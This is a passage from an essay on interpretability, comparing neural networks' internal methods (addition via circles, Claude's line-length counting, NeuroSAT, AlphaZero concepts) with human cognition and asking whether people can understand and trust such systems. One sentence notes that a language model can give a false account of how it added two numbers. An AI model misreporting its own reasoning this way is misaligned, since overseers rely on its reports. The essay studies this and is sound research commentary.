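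These findings conflict less with the stocking study than they seem to. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people had in front of them and meant to weigh, whereas the shoppers didn't mean to weigh the stockings' position. The evidence still strongly supports the narrow claim that people have almost no access to the processes behind perception and memory, though the broader claim that they largely make up their reasons afterwards now looks wrong. For example, someone can give her mother's maiden name at once but can't say how she remembered it. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, add motor learning and some attitudes to the list. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* considers whether training could reveal some of these processes, and warns that people might only get better at guessing about them.

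### How adults add 3 and 4

Educated adults have done small sums thousands of times, so they should find it easy to say how they do them. Young children add by counting. In 1972, Groen and Parkman found that six- and seven-year-olds took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, as if they started from the larger number and counted up. Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer per unit. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* recounts that this seemed too fast for counting, so Groen and Parkman proposed that adults retrieve the answer from memory, a view most psychologists came to accept.

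But if adults retrieve the answer from memory, it is odd that larger sums take them longer. Supporters of retrieval suggest that people practise larger sums less, or that similar sums interfere with each other in memory. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, had 90 students do every sum from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 six times, and asked them in a later session how they had done each one. The researchers then looked at 51 students who said they remembered the answers to nearly all the small sums. For sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4, these students took 47 milliseconds longer for each extra 1 in the total. For sums such as 2 + 6, with a total from 7 to 10 and at least one number above 4, the size of the total made no difference to their speed.

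Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that adults do count, but only with numbers small enough for attention to hold all at once, up to about four. To add 3 and 2, a person moves three places along a stored sequence of numbers and then two more, so quickly that it feels like remembering.

Chen and Campbell (2017), in *“Compacted” procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed the same results. If people counted through both numbers, only the total should matter, so 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long. But the students who said they remembered the answers took 795 milliseconds for 1 + 4 and 843 milliseconds for 2 + 3. Chen and Campbell also thought it strange that adults would automate the clumsier of children's two ways of counting, since most children learn to start from the larger number. They said that an existing model of interference between remembered sums predicted the times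 very well.

In their reply, *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) objected that the critics had removed the break at 4 by ignoring totals of 9 and 10. They added that the interference model wrongly predicts a slowdown for the other small sums too. They did not explain the difference between 1 + 4 and 2 + 3.

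Each side also has other kinds of evidence. Fayol and Thevenot found that showing a plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers speeds up addition, but showing a multiplication sign early doesn't speed up multiplication. This suggests that the plus sign starts a procedure. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that part of the parietal cortex becomes more responsive to the size of very small sums as children grow up, which fits a counting procedure that has become automatic.

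On the other side, Campbell and Chen, in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*, reasoned that anyone who counts from 4 to 7 passes 5 and 6, so practising 4 + 3 should also speed up 4 + 2. When people count through the alphabet, practising B + 3 does help with B + 2. In three experiments with 108 participants, people got faster at the ordinary sums they practised, but this did not speed up the related sums. Andras and Macizo (2025), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, also favour retrieval. Among the 61 children they tested, the older ones still took longer to add two different numbers when the numbers were larger, but the study did not find the change of mechanism that the counting theory predicts.

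The retrieval account seems stronger, mainly because the practice experiments test the steps most directly. But Andras and Macizo call the debate heated, and it concerns some of the simplest thinking adults do. People can't settle it by introspection, since fast counting and remembering would feel the same.

This is good evidence that researchers don't know which procedure people use, but weak evidence that the procedure is strange. The two candidates are counting and remembering, which are familiar to everyone, and neither involves cosines.

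*Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters) reports that many algorithms usually fit a person's behaviour, as they do a network's, and that researchers who look in the brain for parts that match an algorithm's steps often fail to find them. The exceptions include a fly's sense of direction and the way owls locate sounds, and the paper lists the addition network as a similar success for machine learning. Because the failures are so common, some philosophers regard the algorithms in psychology as useful fictions, like the old astronomy that put the earth at the centre and still predicted the planets' positions.

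Morrison and colleagues propose identifying a system's algorithm by what it learns easily next, which is close to Campbell and Chen's reasoning about practice. They trained 100 small networks to turn x into 2x + 2. A network could double the number and then add 2, or add 1 and then double. A network that doubles first should learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, because only one of its steps has to change. By this test, 54 networks added first, 13 doubled first, and the rest didn't clearly do either. The researchers could not find the difference by comparing activations. A complete list of the numbers inside a network or a brain may therefore not reveal its steps.

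### Positions stored as remainders

The brain's system for tracking location is a better example of strangeness. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal reaches any one of many points arranged in a triangular pattern across the floor. Neuroscientists discovered these cells in rats and have since recorded similar activity in people awaiting surgery for epilepsy. One grid cell's firing isn't enough to determine where the animal is, just as the hour on a clock isn't enough to determine the day. But grid cells belong to groups, each with a different distance between points. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (2008), Fiete, Burak and Brookings argued that the groups together store a position as a set of remainders, one from each group.

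Suppose a corridor is 105 steps long, and three groups of cells have patterns that repeat every 3, 5 and 7 steps. At position 52, the first group is one step into its cycle, because 52 is 17 threes with 1 left over. The second is two steps into its cycle and the third is three, so the code for 52 is (1, 2, 3).

| Position | Code | Relation to position 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | (1, 2, 3) | |
| 53 | (2, 3, 4) | one step further on |
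| 62 | (2, 2, 6) | ten steps further on |
| 67 | (1, 2, 4) | the code for 52 with the last group wrong by one |
| 17 | (2, 2, 3) | the code for 52 with the first group wrong by one |

No other position from 0 to 104 has the code (1, 2, 3). The three groups have only 15 states in total, but their combinations distinguish 105 positions. A fourth group with a period of 11 would raise this to 1,155. Movement is also easy to handle, because each group adds the distance to its own remainder and wraps round, without carrying anything to the next group. Ten steps add 1 to the first remainder, 0 to the second and 3 to the third.

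The disadvantage is that small errors can have large effects. Someone pacing out the corridor who loses count by one is wrong by one step, but if the first group of cells is wrong by one, the code puts the animal at 17 instead of 52. An animal could detect many such errors if it used only some of the available codes, because most mistakes would then produce a code that matches no place it could be.

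Real grid cells work in two dimensions and don't have neat whole-number periods, and not everyone accepts that the code works by remainders. Another view is that the widely spaced groups indicate the rough area and the closely spaced ones narrow it down, like the hour and minute hands on a clock. That would make the code much more familiar. The repeating patterns are well established, but nobody finds them by introspection; a person walking to the kitchen in the dark experiences being nearly at the door.

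If Fiete, Burak and Brookings are right, a brain may track an animal's position using remainders on several circles, much as the addition networks use them to add. McCracken and colleagues describe those networks as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the same result that guarantees a different code for each of the 105 positions. This doesn't mean that people add with grid cells, but it makes the networks' method harder to call alien, because a person's brain can use a method that is foreign to everything she consciously does.

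### Counting the characters in a line

In October 2025, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, compared a language model's workings with the same part of neuroscience. The study examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped at a fixed line width. If the lines are 40 characters wide, the current one has 35, and the next word is "umbrella", the model should start a new line because the word won't fit. The input doesn't include the character count, and the model receives text in chunks of varying length, so it has to learn how long each chunk is and add up the lengths.

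The researchers found that the model represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions of its activations. Different features are active over different stretches of the curve, so one might respond to counts around 20 and another to counts around 30. The stretches overlap, and they get wider as the count rises. The researchers likened these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular area.

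Parts of the attention layers measure the remaining space by rotating the curve for the current count against a similar curve for the line's width. The two curves match best when a certain number of characters are left. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple line can separate words that fit from words that don't.

The likeness to place cells may come from the problem rather than from any deeper resemblance between Claude and a rat, since overlapping ranges are a sensible way for almost any system to represent a quantity with many units. The likeness still helps the parity argument. Claude decides where a line should end by turning one curve against another, which sounds bizarre. People who write by hand glance at the space and somehow judge, without counting characters, that "umbrella" won't fit. A neuroscientist's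 description of how the visual system does that might well sound just as odd.

### Whether there is anything simpler to find

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argue in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020) that brains and large neural networks both work by fitting. Each tunes an enormous number of connections to an enormous number of examples, then handles new cases by interpolating between the old ones. On this account, there may be no small set of simple rules behind behaviour, though psychologists have tended to look for one.

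If so, nobody can fairly criticise networks for lacking a tidy design, since brains lack one too. But the addition network shows that we can't reliably infer what a network has learned from how it was trained. Training only fitted it to examples, yet researchers found a short set of equations that described most of what it did. The account also describes recognising a face better than following a proof, where people can often state the rules they are using.

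Lillicrap and Kording, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), point out that a programmer needs fewer than a hundred lines of code to write a network that learns to recognise objects, but no one can summarise the trained network's millions of weights that briefly. They conclude that how such a network learns is far easier to understand than what it has learned. They suspect the same is true of brains, and advise neuroscientists to concentrate on learning and development.

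This is sensible advice for neuroscience, but it is little help to anyone deciding whether to rely on a network. Writing the training code for the addition network did not reveal that the network would use circles. Knowing how a system learned is useful for safety mainly if it helps predict what the system will do.

Jonas and Kording had earlier tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip from an early games console and treated three games, including Donkey Kong, as its behaviours. They removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time, as if studying brain damage. Some removals stopped Donkey Kong but left the other games working. Each transistor contributes to some small operation, such as adding two digits, and the games depend on these operations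 differently, so it would be a mistake to conclude that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The other methods they tried also found real patterns without revealing how the chip was organised.

Defenders of parity can use this to explain why nobody has found a readable design in the brain, since the methods might miss one even if it existed. The same caution applies to networks, because interpretability researchers also remove parts and see what breaks. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly, but they still disagreed for years about a central step of the addition network.

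In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe denying a model's competence only because its mechanism differs from ours as a prejudice, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. The addition network, for example, can add modulo 113, because it gets its sums right by a method that mathematicians can prove correct. Anyone who says it doesn't really add because it uses cosines would have to explain why carrying digits counts as real addition and this method doesn't.

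The charge is fair when the critic's only objection is that the method is different. But the mechanism still matters. If a network adds by looking up answers in a memorised table, for instance, there is a strong reason to doubt it on new sums. Competence also doesn't make a system trustworthy, just as a forger's skill gives a bank more reason to worry about him.

### Why people trust each other anyway

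Much of the parity argument's appeal comes from comparing different levels. A network's weights are unreadable when set beside a person's thoughts, and so are a person's brain cells. This is a good answer to anyone alarmed by the weights themselves. But the woman who added 8 and 7 could describe what she did in words another person would follow, and neither of them needed to know about her brain cells. Yudkowsky claimed that a powerful network has no such description in human concepts. The parity argument doesn't refute that claim, because a system with unreadable parts may or may not have such a description.

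Her description might be wrong, just as a language model can give a false account of how it added two numbers. But people's accounts of deliberate reasoning are accurate enough to teach arithmetic to children, and Morris and colleagues found them fairly accurate about everyday choices too.

A mechanism that looks foreign may still carry out a good method, so its foreignness is no reason to deny that the system can do the task or that people could come to understand it. But even if networks are no stranger than brains, it doesn't follow that anyone understands networks now, since brains are poorly understood too.

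The conclusion about trust is even weaker, because the fact that human thinking is equally strange doesn't show what a learned algorithm tends to do. Strange mechanisms may be harmful even if they are everywhere. People rightly treat octopuses, wasps and bacteria differently, based on what each tends to do, although nobody would recognise any of their mechanisms by introspection.

We trust other people without inspecting their brains, partly because our own are similar. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a person predicts what angry Alice will do by getting a little angry too, which works only between similar minds. Even then it can fail, because similar minds can share blind spots. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Latané and Darley, in which people were less likely to help someone who seemed to be having a seizure if others could hear it too. The participants insisted that the presence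 of others had made no difference, and people who were only told about the experiments also predicted that it would make none.

But similarity also helps us predict how one person will behave from how others have behaved. Once Latané and Darley had found the effect in some people, they had good reason to expect it in others. A 17-year-old can get a driving licence after less than an hour with an examiner because millions of people have passed similar tests, and their record shows roughly how someone who can park and watch the mirrors will drive on a wet night months later. A machine with an unfamiliar mechanism could pass the same test, and we would know much less about how it would drive in those conditions.

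Networks have one advantage over human drivers, because copies of a network have identical weights and what researchers learn about one copy applies to the others. But a new model may work differently from the last. Identical copies also have the same faults, so if one makes a mistake in a particular situation, the others are likely to make it too.

People also trust each other within limits. A dishonest clerk can steal from only one bank, can work only so many hours, and can go to prison. Banks still require a second signature on large payments, even though the clerk and the manager have the same kind of brain. If we applied the same standard to machines, we would ask what a system has done so far, how much harm it could do, and who could stop it. A capable system that runs in thousands of copies might need stricter checks than a clerk does.

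## The case that an unfamiliar algorithm can still be understood

Checks on a machine are easier to design when somebody understands how it works, and people may be able to understand a machine that doesn't work as they do. Neel Nanda, lead author on the study of the addition network, describes the working hypothesis of mechanistic interpretability roughly as follows: networks learn algorithms that people can comprehend, but training does not reward legibility. On this view, studying a network is like reading a program after someone has deleted the comments and renamed every variable at random. The work is slow, but a reader can still recover the program's logic.

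The addition network supports the hypothesis, since researchers can now explain most of a method that no pupil would choose. But the method uses mathematics that was already in textbooks. A network that uses ideas nobody has had before would be a harder test.

### Concepts people have and concepts they could learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort a machine's concepts by whether people can grasp them. People already have some of these concepts and could learn others with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. There may also be concepts that no explanation could convey to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call only this last group alien, a much narrower use of the word than usual, so "untranslatable" is a clearer name.

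An untranslatable concept and one that people haven't learned yet look the same at first. A six-year-old who has never heard of negative numbers can make no sense of "three minus five", but she will probably understand it within a few years. Yudkowsky's claim that the contents of a language model wouldn't translate well holds only if the model has concepts that are untranslatable, or nearly so. A researcher's failure to recognise a pattern is weak evidence that it does.

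Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that few important concepts are untranslatable "explanatory optimism". In the strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class"; in the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and invite others to prove or refute them. But they do argue that interpretability research depends on the weak version, because researchers can't explain a network to people who can't understand most of what drives it.

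One argument that people could understand an unfamiliar algorithm is based on an analogy with general-purpose computers, any of which can run any other's programs given enough time and memory. Human minds may be universal explainers in a similar way, and notes, software and concise explanations could make up for our poor memory and short attention.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because running a program isn't the same as understanding it. A clerk with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and arrive at the right next word without learning why it was right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that an explanation has to compress what it explains, as when one equation and a starting position replace any number of measurements of a swinging pendulum. It doesn't follow from the theory of computation that every network has such a summary, and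 some of Wolfram's learned automata may not have one.

The strong version is also hard to refute until someone defines the complexity class, because its defenders could say that any baffling network belongs to a higher class. The weak version is more plausible but less reassuring, because even if people could understand 95% of a system's important behaviour, the dangerous part might be in the other 5%.

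### Olah's curve

In 2019 Chris Olah, who then led interpretability research at OpenAI, suggested that the answer depends on how capable a network is. His conjecture appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger wrote after long discussions with him. Hubinger warns that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

Olah pictured a graph of how interpretable models are as they become more powerful. The simplest models, such as a formula that prices a house by adding a fixed amount per square metre and per bedroom, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer and interpretability rises again. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image network, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected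 interpretability to keep rising until around human-level performance, after which models would begin to use concepts that were still crisp but "now quite alien".

He was unusually hopeful about what patient researchers could achieve before that point. He thought that researchers willing to inspect every neuron could turn a network into faithful, readable code. But the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A person can follow any given part of the kernel, but probably nobody has all of it in mind.

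Hubinger doubts the final fall in interpretability. He thinks it reflects the limits of an unaided human overseer, and that with powerful assistance interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off. This helps only if people can check the assistance. If an AI assistant can follow a concept but can't explain it to anyone, its users have to trust the assistant instead of the original system.

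The curve also combines how crisp a network's concepts are with how familiar they are to people, though the two can vary separately. The addition network belongs near the left of the graph because it is tiny and does one simple task, yet its circles are both crisp and unfamiliar. Unfamiliar concepts can therefore appear before networks reach human-level performance, and people can sometimes understand them.

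Recent evidence fits some parts of the curve better than others. The small networks that Kumar and colleagues trained to draw a skull have a muddled internal structure, as the curve's first fall predicts. But the evolved networks had the same layout and were neatly organized, so a lack of capacity can't have caused the muddle, and how a network learns seems to matter as well as its size.

### A network that solves logic puzzles

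A study of NeuroSAT, a network trained on a kind of logic puzzle called Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, gives better evidence that clear concepts accompany competence. The puzzle is like deciding who comes to a party so that every condition on a long list is met. Each condition has three parts, and at least one of them has to hold. For example, one condition might be that Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carl stays away.

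If all three people come, only Ann's presence meets that condition, so Ann "supports" it, and the condition fails if she cancels. A decision that supports ten conditions is best left alone because changing it would break all ten, while a decision that supports none can change without breaking anything. Programmers had used support in their own SAT methods before anyone trained a network on the problem.

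In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for such ideas inside NeuroSAT. The network keeps 128 numbers for each possible decision, such as "Ann comes", and revises them over many rounds. Two directions account for about 98% of the variation in these numbers. Along the main one, decisions the network currently accepts fall on one side of zero and those it rejects fall on the other. The more support a decision has, the farther it lies from zero. In the first round, the network gives each person the answer favoured by most of the conditions that mention them. Afterwards it revises only decisions near zero, where support is low.

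The pattern was clearest when the network succeeded. On densely constrained puzzles that it solved, 81% of the decisions without support fell in the expected range. The figure was 60% when it failed, and 46% when it ended far from any solution. Olah expected a similar relation between weaker and stronger models. The cause is unclear, though, because a hard puzzle might both make the representation less clear and cause the network to fail.

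Shoham and colleagues also altered puzzles in which some people's answers are fixed, meaning they are the same in every solution. They added a single condition that contradicted three fixed answers, which made a puzzle of about 15,000 conditions impossible. The network moved those three answers into the zone without support. It didn't do this when the added condition involved three people whose answers weren't fixed.

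They then used what they had learned to rewrite NeuroSAT as a textbook algorithm. They also built a simpler network with 91% fewer weights. It failed to learn from the original training task, but it solved puzzles as well as NeuroSAT once they trained it to imitate a compressed version of NeuroSAT's internal numbers. They also added one of the concepts to WalkSAT, a handwritten method that repeatedly changes a decision involved in some unmet condition, and WalkSAT then reached solutions about 1.5 times as fast. Sharkey and colleagues count this sort of practical use as a test of understanding, and the work on NeuroSAT does well on it.

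Shoham and colleagues say the textbook version captures the network's guiding principles but not exactly how it carries them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps, and the textbook version doesn't meet the stricter standard.

NeuroSAT is also a poor test of whether people can understand unfamiliar ideas, because the concepts the researchers found in it were ones people had already used to design SAT methods. The researchers found these concepts mostly by marking known quantities, such as support, on plots of the network's numbers, which is a poor way to find new ones. The addition network does use an unfamiliar method. The researchers say the analysis of it makes cause and effect clear, but that it is still difficult to get a "human-explainable explanation" from it.

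### Learning from a superhuman chess player

The last part of Olah's curve concerns systems that are better than people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, plays chess better than people do, and it learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games. In a 2025 PNAS article, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported trying to teach some of its concepts to four leading grandmasters.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished lines of play it preferred from lines it rejected. They kept concepts that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and dropped any that another network couldn't learn from examples.

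The four grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played. When they tried new positions based on the same concepts, all four did better than they had at the start. So at least some of the knowledge in a superhuman system seems to have been new to experts but possible for them to learn, as explanatory optimism predicts.

Four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The selection of concepts is a bigger obstacle to generalising. The researchers had discarded concepts that a student network couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The players were also among the best in the world, and a concept that only they can learn is understandable to humans in a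 rather limited sense.

The experiment resembles an approach Olah had hoped for, which he called using AI as a microscope. People would look inside a system to find out what it had learned about the world, then make their own decisions instead of asking the system to act. He thought this was unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves.

The grandmasters learned from examples, but a word would often be more convenient. In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good word would be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative.

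Researchers tried this proposal by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. These results show that a new word can help people direct a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the results don't show people learning a new concept from the model, which is the part of the proposal that matters most here.

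### Distinctions that no human concept fits

Pierucci and colleagues think some of a model's concepts, which they call xeno-representations, may have no adequate human counterpart. They argue that there are more ways to divide a continuous space of activations than there are possible descriptions. They acknowledge that real computers store activations with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states. Every division of those states then has a description, but it may be only a list of the states on one side, which can be too long to be practical.

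Suppose part of a network consists of 40 units, each either on or off. It has about 1.1 trillion possible states. Most ways of dividing these states into two groups have no pattern, and describing one takes about one bit per state, or 137 gigabytes.

However, the network couldn't use most of these divisions either. To respond differently to the two groups, its later layers would have to work out which group a state belonged to, and a finite list of weights determines everything those layers do. Any distinction the network uses therefore has a description no longer than its design and weights. The remaining worry is that the shortest description of some distinction it does use may run to billions of numbers that mean nothing to anyone.

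Pierucci and colleagues claim to have proved only a possibility. They say that most divisions are arbitrary, and that one counts as a representation only if it plays a stable part in the network's computation. But they are less clear about what puts a representation outside human concepts. They formally define xeno-representations as those without an adequate counterpart in the concepts available to people. By that definition, AlphaZero's new concepts might have qualified until the grandmasters learned them. Elsewhere they suggest that people are incapable of having such concepts, which is a stronger claim. Explanatory optimists can accept the weaker claim, because they expect people to learn new concepts.

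The paper's most useful idea is the distinction between locating a representation and saying what it means. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a chord sequence that seems about to resolve but doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" loosely describes all of these, but the feature might respond to something more exact that has no name. Researchers could still give it a number, record when it was active, change it, and measure what happened. They could study it this way for years, much as doctors can diagnose and treat a syndrome before they know its cause.

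This suggests that people can study things they can't put into words. It also shows why locating a feature isn't enough to understand it. A researcher who knows that feature 4,017 makes a model more cautious in a thousand test conversations may have little idea what it will do in a new kind of conversation. A correct account of what the feature means would help predict that.

To find xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for internal structures that researchers can locate repeatedly, that change the model's behaviour when altered, and that people can't label consistently. The last condition is difficult to interpret because people might disagree about a label when the concept is new, when the tool has merged two familiar concepts, or when nobody has thought about it for long enough. Even many failed labels can't show that a good one is impossible, though finding one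 would show that the candidate was ordinary.

### How to tell whether an explanation is correct

An account of a network may be easy to understand but wrong. One of the main formal tests of such accounts comes from the theory of causal abstraction. Researchers make matching changes to the proposed algorithm and the network, then check whether the two respond alike.

Psychologists give children and apes a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, the answer is yes for two hearts beside two stars, and also for a heart and a star beside a cup and a spoon. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

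Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations encode whether the left pair matches. She runs the network on two hearts and two stars, but replaces those activations with the ones from a run in which the left pair didn't match. If she is right, the network's answer should change to no. The score is the proportion of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

A network usually spreads the verdict over many activations that also carry other information. Researchers therefore train a map that rewrites the activations to separate the verdict from the rest. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which turn the axes without bending the space. A rotation was enough to find the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network.

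Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak conditions, the test becomes worthless if researchers allow any reversible map. For every algorithm that gets the right answers, there is then some map that gives it a perfect score. The proof assumes that the possible inputs could be put in a numbered list and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that would produce it. Finally, the network has to be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and has to do the task correctly.

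This happens because an unrestricted map can work like a codebook. The activations differ for every input, so the map can pair each set of activations with whatever value the algorithm needs at that point. A network that had memorised its answers could then appear to compute them.

The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find one. They gave language models of different sizes unfinished sentences to complete. For example, if Anna and Ben go to a market and Ben gives an apple to someone, the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm they tested uses the order in which the names appear to choose the right one. Only the larger models had learned the task, but flexible maps achieved perfect scores on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. An untrained model doesn't contain the algorithm, so the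 maps must have supplied much of it.

In the largest model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Simpler flexible maps also began to work as training went on. This fits the rising part of Olah's curve, since the relevant information became easier to find as the model improved. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the result as support for linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have been doing part of the task too.

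Allowing only linear maps avoids the worst results, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in ways that no linear map can untangle. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) states that nobody has found a comparable case in a large pretrained language model. That is weaker evidence for linear storage than it sounds, because most researchers search with linear methods.

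The most constructive response to the problem is Geiger and colleagues' reply to Sutter and colleagues. They accept the theorem and even accept that the network implements all those algorithms in a minimal sense. A researcher can still use a complicated map to work out which internal changes will have which effects. But they deny that this makes the map a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases, because we seldom want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen.

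They give the example of a child who can do the pair-matching task with shapes and faces. If she has learned the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also be able to do the task with arrows. If she can't, she has learned something narrower. Likewise, a map that reflects how a network really works should still hold when the inputs change in ways the algorithm ignores.

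One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this. The successful maps had passed a test on new sentences with familiar names, but when the researchers tested a map on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training data, its score was low. Testing an explanation only on new examples of the same kind is therefore not enough. The algorithm treats all names alike, so changing the names is a fair test of whether the model does too. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and colleagues, which located the variables a model used for tasks such as judging whether a price fell within a range. Knowing these variables helped predict when the model would still be right after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different currency.

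This solves much of the problem in practice, though researchers still have to work out which changes to try. They can swap names and currencies because they already know these are irrelevant, but a network might depend on something they have never thought of varying.

### Whose categories are they?

Researchers may also make an explanation look familiar. Many tools split a model's activations into thousands of features. People read the examples that activate each feature, label it, and often group by hand the features that seem to belong together. The finished diagram uses human categories partly because people chose the labels and groups.

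Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that some of this is unavoidable. Researchers don't specify which concepts a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for extracting features, should find, but by using one they still assume that features are linear and that only a few are active at a time. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers commonly judge even these methods by whether people can label the results. A new concept might therefore look like a fault in the tool.

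Researchers can test a grouping, however, by swapping features. If the model uses the grouped features in the same way, swapping one for another within the group should have little effect on later steps, and swapping one for a feature outside the group should have more. If the grouping fails this test, the researchers probably imposed it. Passing doesn't make it the only correct grouping, and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can use a rougher explanation than someone who wants a formal guarantee about it.

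It also helps to measure how much of a model's answer the labelled groups leave out. If they account for nearly all of it, unfamiliar concepts can contribute little. If they account for half, the rest could be noise, ordinary concepts that nobody has labelled yet, or something new. A diagram of only the labelled half would look equally familiar in all three cases.

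## What language models do when they add two numbers

The addition network was trained only on one table of sums. A language model learns to add while learning to predict all kinds of text, so it may use a different method.

Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and in several of the models discussed here a two-digit number is a single token. The model therefore receives "59" as one item from a long list, with no indication that it contains a 5 and a 9, just as the addition network received 60 as a single 1 among zeros. To use the method taught at school, which starts from separate digits, the model would first have to learn which numbers end in 9. Some networks do work digit by digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer network trained on ordinary addition split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used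 different procedures for different positions.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example from a large model is 36 + 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, gets 95 without writing out any steps.

Because features share neurons, the researchers studied a stand-in for Claude, which *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls a replacement model. It replaces some of Claude's layers with more interpretable parts trained to imitate them. The researchers used it to graph which features influenced which others on a particular prompt, then tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

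The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. It includes features for adding something near 57 and for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and these activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

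Neither path carries a one. In the method taught at school, the tens digits 3 and 5 add up to 8, and the carried one makes it 9. The model's estimate already includes the units, and it can be off by several without changing the answer, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. But an estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85 than to 95, and the answer would have been wrong by exactly ten, the same error a person makes by forgetting to carry.

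The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in the addition table that children memorise, and Claude also uses it outside arithmetic. It was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. The 6 + 9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict the end of a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6. These results are good evidence that the feature takes part in adding and doesn't just recognise printed sums.

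But Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The example shows that Claude can add this way, but Claude may add other numbers differently.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a method closer to the addition network's. They tested three openly available models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

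In all three models, each number had a position on several circles and along a line. A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, like a spring, so the researchers call the arrangement a generalised helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. These periods are less strange than the addition network's frequencies of 14 and 35. The circles with periods 10 and 100 are like the last two wheels of a car's mechanical mileage counter, which return to their starting points every ten miles and every hundred miles. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

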